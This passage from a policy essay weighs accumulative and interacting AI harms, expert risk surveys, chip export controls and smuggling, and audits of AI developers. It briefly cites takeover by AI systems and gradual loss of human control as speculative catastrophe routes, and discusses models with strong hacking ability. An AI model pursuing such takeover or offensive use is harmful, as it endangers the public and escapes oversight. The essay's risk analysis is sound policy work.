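Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a developer cannot predict such effects by testing one model before release. A flaw that rarely matters in one copy could matter a great deal if most banks used the model, and agents that respond to one another in a financial market could turn a small error into a crash. Both are possibilities, and the evidence that models make the same mistakes comes mostly from exam questions. A better test would run the same attacks against several organisations that use different models and count how often all of them failed.

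### Harms that make one another worse

Failures can also do more damage together than the same failures would do separately. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, builds an argument on this, which he calls a polycrisis threat model. It has three claims:

- **Harms:** AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents, unemployment and wider access to weapons.
- **Interaction:** these harms together will be much worse than the sum of what each would have done alone.
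- **Catastrophe:** the combined harm will be large enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential, for example through extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

The last claim requires something worse than a global catastrophe, which people could recover from. Bales could therefore be wrong about that claim and still be right that interacting harms might do severe damage worldwide.

His main reason for thinking that harms interact is that some weaken a society's ability to deal with others. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest, which makes governing harder. Rich people can protect themselves from many harms, so they may see less need to act. Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what the problem is. Responding to emergencies also uses up money and staff. When the Covid pandemic was at its worst, Britain's health system had little spare capacity.

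When emergency capacity is limited, failures that happen together can do more harm than the same failures would do separately. Suppose a country's emergency teams can handle ten serious computer failures a month, and each failure costs $1 million if they handle it and $5 million if they can't. Ten ransomware attacks in a month would cost $10 million, and so would ten failures from a faulty update. If both happened in the same month, the teams could handle only ten of the twenty failures, and the total cost would be $60 million instead of $20 million. Something similar can happen within a company when many new security flaws appear at once, because the average repair takes longer and attackers have more time to exploit every flaw.

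Interactions between failures can also help. Bales accepts that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. In a small example from 2026, OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records. Bales leaves such cases aside because he is exploring how things could go badly wrong. That is reasonable for his purpose, but it means his argument cannot establish whether harmful or helpful interactions are more common.

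He describes three ways the weakened society could end in catastrophe: extreme concentration of power, gradual loss of human control over important decisions, or a takeover by AI systems. He calls all three speculative. He notes only in a footnote that a weakened society would also be more vulnerable to a pandemic or a nuclear war. This possibility is the closest to dual-use technology, and it needs fewer new assumptions than the other three because both dangers already exist.

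### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that many smaller disruptions could gradually weaken the economy, politics and public trust until an event that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She calls this the accumulative hypothesis. Most writing about AI and human extinction instead imagines a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control.

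She illustrates it with an invented scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, fake material has made people distrust the news, and badly secured household devices have given criminals a large network to attack from. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Already unstable markets collapse, and people riot, no longer believing official announcements. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

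The scenario as a whole can be improbable even though each event in it could plausibly cause the next. If there were six steps, each with a 50% chance of following from the last, the chance of all six happening would be about 1.6%. Other chains of events could also lead to collapse, so its overall chance might be higher.

The evidence for the two arguments is much stronger at the beginning than at the end.

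| Step | Evidence | What Bales and Kasirzadeh have to assume |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes several kinds of harm | Break-ins and thefts that people carried out with AI | The harms will become much larger |
| Large harms use up the capacity to respond | Hospitals during Covid | Harms from AI will be as large and last as long |
| Together the harms are much worse than their sum | Plausible mechanisms, but no measurements for AI | Harmful interactions will outweigh helpful ones |
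| Society passes a threshold and cannot recover | None | Such a threshold exists and AI could push society past it |

Kasirzadeh acknowledges a gap in the last step. She leaves it to other work to find the thresholds, and says that researchers still have to build models of the feedback and check them against historical data. She also considers the objection that the hypothesis is too complex to be useful, and replies that complexity is realistic and helps people decide what to monitor. That reply will be more convincing once someone identifies a measurement that gives warning of a collapse.

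### What 272 experts expected

Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so researchers sometimes ask experts how likely one is. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to compare AI risks. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then change their own.

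The 272 participants came from 37 countries and worked in universities, companies, governments and civil society. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial pieces of research on AI risk or governance. The researchers or a colleague invited some of them, and others volunteered. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 completed the survey. The survey ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people finished all three.

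The study covered 24 kinds of risk, and participants judged the severity only of the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments would add no new safeguards against AI risks, and again assuming that they would make practical, cost-effective efforts.

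Without new safeguards, the average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With practical safeguards, both estimates fell to about 12%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

The formula for many holders should not be used to turn 18 risks of 10% into an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined chance, and they warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap, since a biological weapon designed with AI could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

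The financial threshold is low, too. A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of annual world output, and if insurers and governments spread the cost, most people might barely notice it. Forecasting tournaments that used much stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for 2030. The two sets of figures are compatible because they are for very different events.

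People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and specialists tend to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than forecasters with good track records do. Seeing other people's answers can correct misunderstandings, but it also makes the final answers less independent. The study's ranking is more useful than its percentages. The category of weapons and cyberattacks ranked near the top for severity, and when all the participants chose their three greatest concerns from the whole list, more of them picked it than any other risk.

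### Shocks that societies have absorbed

Societies absorb most shocks, and this is the strongest reason to doubt that local failures could add up to global harm. Hospitals reopened after WannaCry. The companies that NotPetya hit rebuilt their systems, and the damage was a tenth of the financial threshold in the Delphi study. "Black October" produced far fewer confirmed victims than people had feared. No known failure of an AI system has come close to causing a global catastrophe.

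Kasirzadeh considers a historical version of this objection, that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected than any earlier civilisation, so a failure in one place can spread everywhere, as Covid did.

Covid supports only part of that reply. It spread worldwide within months and disrupted trade and daily life, but most economies recovered, and the connections that spread it also let scientists share data and companies distribute vaccines. It is therefore better evidence that harm can spread quickly than that a collapse could be permanent. But it also killed millions of people, so a society can absorb a shock and still suffer a catastrophe. The objection is strong against the claim that AI harms will end civilisation, but weaker against the claim that they could do severe damage across much of the world.

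The record with AI is also very short. The models that made the largest jumps in hacking ability appeared in April 2026. A 21% chance over five years is about 4.6% a year if it stays constant, so even a worried expert would have expected one year to pass without a catastrophe. The record of earlier cyberattacks is longer, but it comes from a time when sophisticated attacks required skilled people.

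Researchers could test part of the disagreement without waiting for a disaster by comparing how long hospitals take to recover from an attack in months with many attacks and in months with few, adjusting for severity. If recovery took much longer in the busy months, responders would be running out of capacity, as Bales fears. If it took no longer, the harms would still be separate, at least at the present rate of attack.

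## Limiting the spread, preparing for it, or improving the institutions

Governments and companies can try to keep dangerous AI capabilities from spreading, prepare society for attackers who have them, or make the organisations that handle them fail less often. Most advocates want some of each. They disagree about how long restrictions can work and how much competence to expect from governments.

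### The case for limiting the spread

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes ways to keep the most dangerous AI away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. (It has a separate plan for rival great powers, which would deter one another by threatening sabotage.) Governments would track high-end AI chips and stop smuggling, which the paper calls compute security. Information security would protect model weights and research ideas from hackers, spies and disloyal employees. Companies would also need safeguards that detect and block malicious use, much as DNA suppliers screen orders.

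The plan would treat AI chips like enriched uranium, because few companies can make them. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its benchmark results, and conclude that a group without chips can't do much. They also expect rivals to cooperate, because no government gains when terrorists get dual-use AI. The United States helped Russia secure its uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed for much the same reason.

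A company selling advanced chips would need a licence that named the buyer, and would have to report later transfers. Inspectors would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras there would show whether the chips were still in place. The chips could also check their own location by exchanging signals with known landmarks. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres from the landmark. A chip in the wrong country could switch itself off. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such features to reduce smuggling but not to end it.

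The computing needed for a given AI capability falls every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a small nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She expects controls on AI misuse to become more intrusive and less effective in the same way.

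### How many chips smugglers moved

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These restrictions test whether a government can keep track of chips once a company has sold them. They are an imperfect test of the plan, because China has far more money than a terrorist group.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, or about a third of all the AI computing power there. The 90% interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

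Part of the estimate starts from indictments and news reports, which allege that smugglers diverted, or data centres could not account for, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI then has to guess how many of these reached China and how much smuggling nobody noticed. In a simplified example where half of them arrived, the total would be 1.5 million if those 150,000 were 10% of all smuggled chips, 600,000 if they were 25%, and under 190,000 if they were 80%. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10% to 80% plausible.

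Epoch AI also multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each one handles. This gives a median of about 700,000, compared with 530,000 from the first method. The rough agreement is mildly reassuring, though both methods use some of the same news reports. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, had earlier estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, but Epoch AI borrowed part of its method, so the two organizations' estimates are not fully independent.

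Trade statistics provide more independent evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling, although customs agencies sometimes record the same goods differently.

### The bureau that enforces the controls

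The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, has fewer than 200 special agents, about a dozen of them abroad. It has asked Congress for 290 more, according to *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026), an article on the partisan site RedState that partly relays reporting by *The Atlantic*. Congress gave the whole bureau $191 million for the 2024 fiscal year. In the largest smuggling case so far, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment.

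In the 2025 fiscal year, BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks, in which officials verify who has the exported goods and what they are for. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* reports that officers stationed abroad carried out about 88% of them. If there were a dozen such officers, each did about 135 checks, or more than one every two working days, covering every kind of controlled product.

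Prosecutions have increased. BIS investigations led to 65 criminal convictions that year, and total penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But these totals cover all exports, and one penalty against Cadence, which sells chip-design tools, made up $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties.

Enforcement can also be slow. A Bloomberg investigation cited by Epoch AI found that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and visited the company in June 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. It did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, which names companies that need special licences to buy controlled American technology, until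 23 November 2026. Nobody has proved in court that the missing processors went to China.

CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* quotes four former officials who describe a stop to new listings and the loss of up to 50 skilled staff in 18 months. One said BIS officers had found suspicious activity at sites in Southeast Asia and that their directors did nothing. The officials spoke anonymously and may have grievances, but public records confirm that BIS listed no companies for over a year after 9 October 2025. RedState adds that Commerce assigned some agents, typically three or four at a time, to guard the commerce secretary. The department cited threats against him, and nobody outside it knows whether this hindered any smuggling case.

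### Changes of policy since 2025

BIS has also had to enforce rules that kept changing. The table draws on Epoch AI, CBS News, Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) and the law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

| Date | Change in US policy |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which requires licences for advanced chips worldwide and controls the weights of the most advanced models |
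| April 2025 | Commerce requires licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration abandons the Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | The administration lifts the H20 restriction; it later allows sales of the stronger H200 |
| May 2026 | BIS confirms that Chinese-owned companies need licences for the best chips wherever they are based |
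| November 2026 | A new rule restricts remote use of chips, adds licences for several countries and formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule |

The officials who wrote the rule disagreed about whether the May 2026 notice closed a loophole or restated existing law, so companies could hardly have been expected to follow the rule.

The November rule closes a larger gap. Chinese companies had been able to use chips they could not legally import by renting them in foreign data centres. A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre gives companies from China or other restricted countries remote use of more computing power than about 760 H100s provide. If the data centre will not provide enough information about its customers, the supplier is legally presumed to know this.

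This makes private companies do much of the checking. Powers (2026) warns in *Mind the Gap* that BIS has been engaging less with industry while it concentrates on enforcement, which could make the checking harder.

Rescinding the Diffusion Rule also removed its general control on model weights. The government can still act against particular models, as it did when export controls forced Anthropic to make Mythos 5 unavailable.

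### What the controls achieved

The controls have probably slowed China at the frontier. As of 20 October 2026, no released Chinese model was thought to have used as many as 10²⁶ computing operations in training, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The largest had used about a fifth of that. Chinese buyers also often pay 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price for smuggled chips.

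Export controls on chips did not keep a dangerous capability from spreading, as the release of GLM-5.3 showed. A gang might need eight H100s to run a large open-weight model. If gangs got one in every 10,000 of the estimated 660,000 smuggled chips, they would have 66, enough for eight such gangs. A gang outside the restricted countries could rent the chips.

This record supports Toner's distinction between controlling the frontier and controlling a fixed capability. She thinks chip controls could limit how many organisations build the giant computing clusters needed for frontier models, but calls them useless for stopping somebody with eight processors in a basement. More inspectors would help much more with controlling large clusters than with stopping people who use only a few processors.

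### The precedent of CoCom

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through a committee in Paris known as CoCom. It kept common lists of goods that members would not sell to the Soviet bloc without the others' consent. No treaty bound the members, and each enforced the lists through its own laws.

Between 1982 and 1984, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could make quieter submarine propellers. The Norwegian state-owned firm Kongsberg supplied the controllers. Toshiba Machine had told the Japanese authorities it was exporting simpler equipment. Someone who had worked on the deal reported it to CoCom in 1985, but Japanese officials accepted the company's denial and did not act until 1987.

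CoCom also had trouble controlling technology once it became common. IBM launched its PC AT in 1984, and in 1989 the United States lifted its controls on computers of that class because manufacturers outside CoCom were selling them widely. Soviet computing still stayed years behind, though central planning probably explains part of the lag.

CoCom worked best when its members made nearly all of a product. That is still roughly true of the best AI chips, but Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so American and allied controls on those models would need China's help.

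### China's draft rules

China may provide some of that help. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code or automatically alters it to escape detection. The ban would apply if the technology meets set thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Exporters would need a licence for AI technology that helps find software flaws.

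Companies would also need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights. According to ChinaTalk, a model would count as large if it was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least two trillion weights, or ranks in the world's top ten on any of several measures.

The controls have large exemptions. They do not cover technology that is already public, so GLM-5.3 would remain available. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that open-source AI could get automatic licences, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the proposals do not cover access through an API. ChinaTalk notes that companies have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final.

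The public consultation closed in November. So far the only requirement in force is to register exports of the listed technologies. But the draft may already be having an effect, since Ding and Anderson report that Chinese developers released models with weaker offensive skills after the government announced the draft.

The commerce ministry says it wants to prevent misuse by "non-state actors or malicious entities", which is the common interest that Hendrycks and colleagues predicted. ChinaTalk thinks the rules on frontier models serve mainly to protect intellectual property. The government could have both motives, but if it mostly wants to protect its companies' designs, it has less reason to police a cheap tool that criminals could use.

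### Preparing for the spread

Toner would prepare for a dangerous capability in the time before it spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer. The buffer begins when people can see what a model will soon let attackers do, and ends when such models are widely available. Her examples include training the operators of critical infrastructure, building defensive tools with the best models, and stockpiling protective equipment. She says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers the list only as a sketch.

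A government can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread or by recognising the danger earlier. Toner therefore supports limited delays, such as keeping new frontier models private for a while. She objects to policies that try to restrict a capability indefinitely.

How much a buffer helps depends on how fast people can adapt. Suppose organisations start adapting when the capability first appears, and each has the same chance of finishing in any given month. The table shows what share would have finished by the time the buffer ends.

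| Average time to adapt | Four-month buffer | Twelve-month buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month, such as installing a patch | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 year, such as replacing old software | 28% | 63% |
| 3 years, such as replacing hospital equipment | 11% | 28% |

As with repairs and attacks, only the ratio of the two times matters. About four months passed between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. With these invented figures, that is long enough for patches but much too short for equipment, so hospitals would have to start on the equipment before the capability appears.

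Toner admits that this may not be enough. She writes that if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, "I don't particularly like our chances." A new technique could also greatly improve the hacking ability of models that people have already downloaded. Z.AI's further training of GLM-5.2 shows that a large improvement of this kind is possible.

### The case for resilience

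Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, make a stronger case against restrictions in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that a state trying to stop the spread of AI would have to restrict open-weight models and even API access, and would need more power with each new generation of models. In their view, such rules would burden companies and ordinary users because of what a few criminals might do. They compare this with the US government's attempt to control encryption software, which courts and later administrations rolled back. Encryption then became the basis of online banking and shopping.

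Some people would rather spend the effort on resilience than on limiting the spread. They would improve defences for schools, hospitals and power grids, reward people who report software flaws, and screen DNA orders. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI, and they don't depend on a single barrier that a cheaper way to train models could defeat.

Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is automated software testing. For years, freely available programs have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and they have helped defenders more than attackers. The comparison is useful but incomplete, because those tools mostly found faults that a skilled person then had to turn into an attack, whereas recent models can also build the exploit. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that this change could temporarily upset the balance between attack and defence, and that poorly defended organisations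 are at real risk.

Supporters of resilience count it as an advantage that it imposes no costs on AI companies. But a hospital might reasonably object to paying for protection against a risk that somebody else created. Taxpayers or AI companies could pay instead, but that would require a law.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have been poor at building resilience, and they describe the US federal response so far as underwhelming. Resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which is harder than issuing an order to a few AI companies. This seriously weakens their argument, since a government too disorganised to enforce export controls could also fail to protect thousands of hospitals. They reply that governments will have to learn to make policy properly anyway, because AI will not be the last dangerous technology.

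### Did an open model as capable as Mythos matter?

The release of GLM-5.3 was an early test of whether society could cope with a dangerous open model. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his claim from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had crossed the same threshold as Mythos and, after more than a month, had caused little visible harm. He argued that people who predicted a disaster had made a claim that events could refute.

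On 30 October, after the "Black October" disclosures, Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for an expensive and turbulent change in how people work with software. He still distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing.

That distinction is sensible, but GLM-5.3 is weak evidence about what would have happened in April. By August, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for four months and had found thousands of serious flaws. The small amount of visible harm might mean the danger was exaggerated, or it might mean the delay worked. Researchers could partly separate these explanations by taking the flaws that Anthropic's partners repaired before August and checking how many of them GLM-5.3 could have exploited.

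### Audits and embedded evaluators

Other proposals try to make AI companies more reliable. Illinois's SB 315 relies on independent audits, in which an outside firm checks whether a developer follows its own safety policy. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed going further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* by embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match the commitment.

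The case for embedding evaluators in AI companies is that they can see problems as they develop. METR's investigators reached OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face and had six days to investigate. An evaluator already there in June might have questioned the decision to let the suspicious run continue. But that would have helped only if the evaluator could see the alarm and had the authority to stop the run, or at least to warn the board.

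The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants and limits how long they may stay at one site, so that they do not become too close to the staff. Even so, the resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio missed signs that leaking acid was eating a deep hole in the reactor's lid, which workers discovered in 2002. The commission had also let the plant's owner postpone an inspection, and its inspector general concluded that it had done so largely to save the company money.

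### Who checks the checkers

Companies usually pay the auditors that examine them. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, about half of it for consulting, and approved accounts that hid large debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board to inspect auditors. No comparable body inspects AI evaluators, whose methods are much less settled than those of accounting.

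The accidents of 2026 suggest that it needs one, because Irregular and the British government's own institute both exposed outsiders to the behaviour they were testing for.

Government enforcers need checking too. On 20 November 2026, Commerce's inspector general began a review of how BIS oversees advanced chips. Such a review can embarrass an agency into improving, but it comes after the failure. Requiring AI evaluators to publish their mistakes and to have a different organisation sometimes repeat their tests would probably catch more problems than more promises would.

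### What is enforceable today

The European Union has the strongest legal powers over AI developers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and test a model or appoint experts to do so. It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that has already been released. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must assess severe risks, secure their models and report serious incidents.

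California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A theft of model weights counts as an incident only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer might not have to report the theft until somebody had used the stolen model to hurt people. A more useful scheme would cover thefts and near misses, and protect employees who report them.

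The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. A company that breaks its promise faces bad publicity but no penalty under the accord. Commitments to admit embedded evaluators are also voluntary. An evaluator on an eight-week contract knows that the company can decline to renew it.

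### How the responses affect one another

| | Limiting the spread | Preparing for it | Improving the institutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure it addresses | Smuggling, theft and early release | Slow repairs and weak local defences | Ignored warnings, careless tests and poor security |
| Main cost | Lost sales and research, more government surveillance, and less access for honest users | Public money and staff for many organisations, perhaps for attacks that never come | Slower development, auditors' fees and more people with access to secrets |
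| How it helps the others | Delays give defenders and regulators time | Strong defences make a failed restriction or audit less dangerous | Competent agencies enforce limits better and give earlier warnings |
| How it undercuts the others | Restrictions can deny defenders the best tools and outside researchers the access they need | Better defences can weaken support for limits and audits | Rules on careful companies may push users towards models that nobody audits |

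Some of these conflicts are easier to manage than others. An embedded evaluator is one more person who could leak a model, but can often test it on the developer's computers without receiving a copy of the weights.

Deciding who should benefit from a delay is harder. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, large software companies could use it to look for flaws, but a small clinic could not. The clinic benefited only if its suppliers fixed their products and it installed the fixes before August. A longer delay would have given the clinic more time, but it would still have needed someone to install them.
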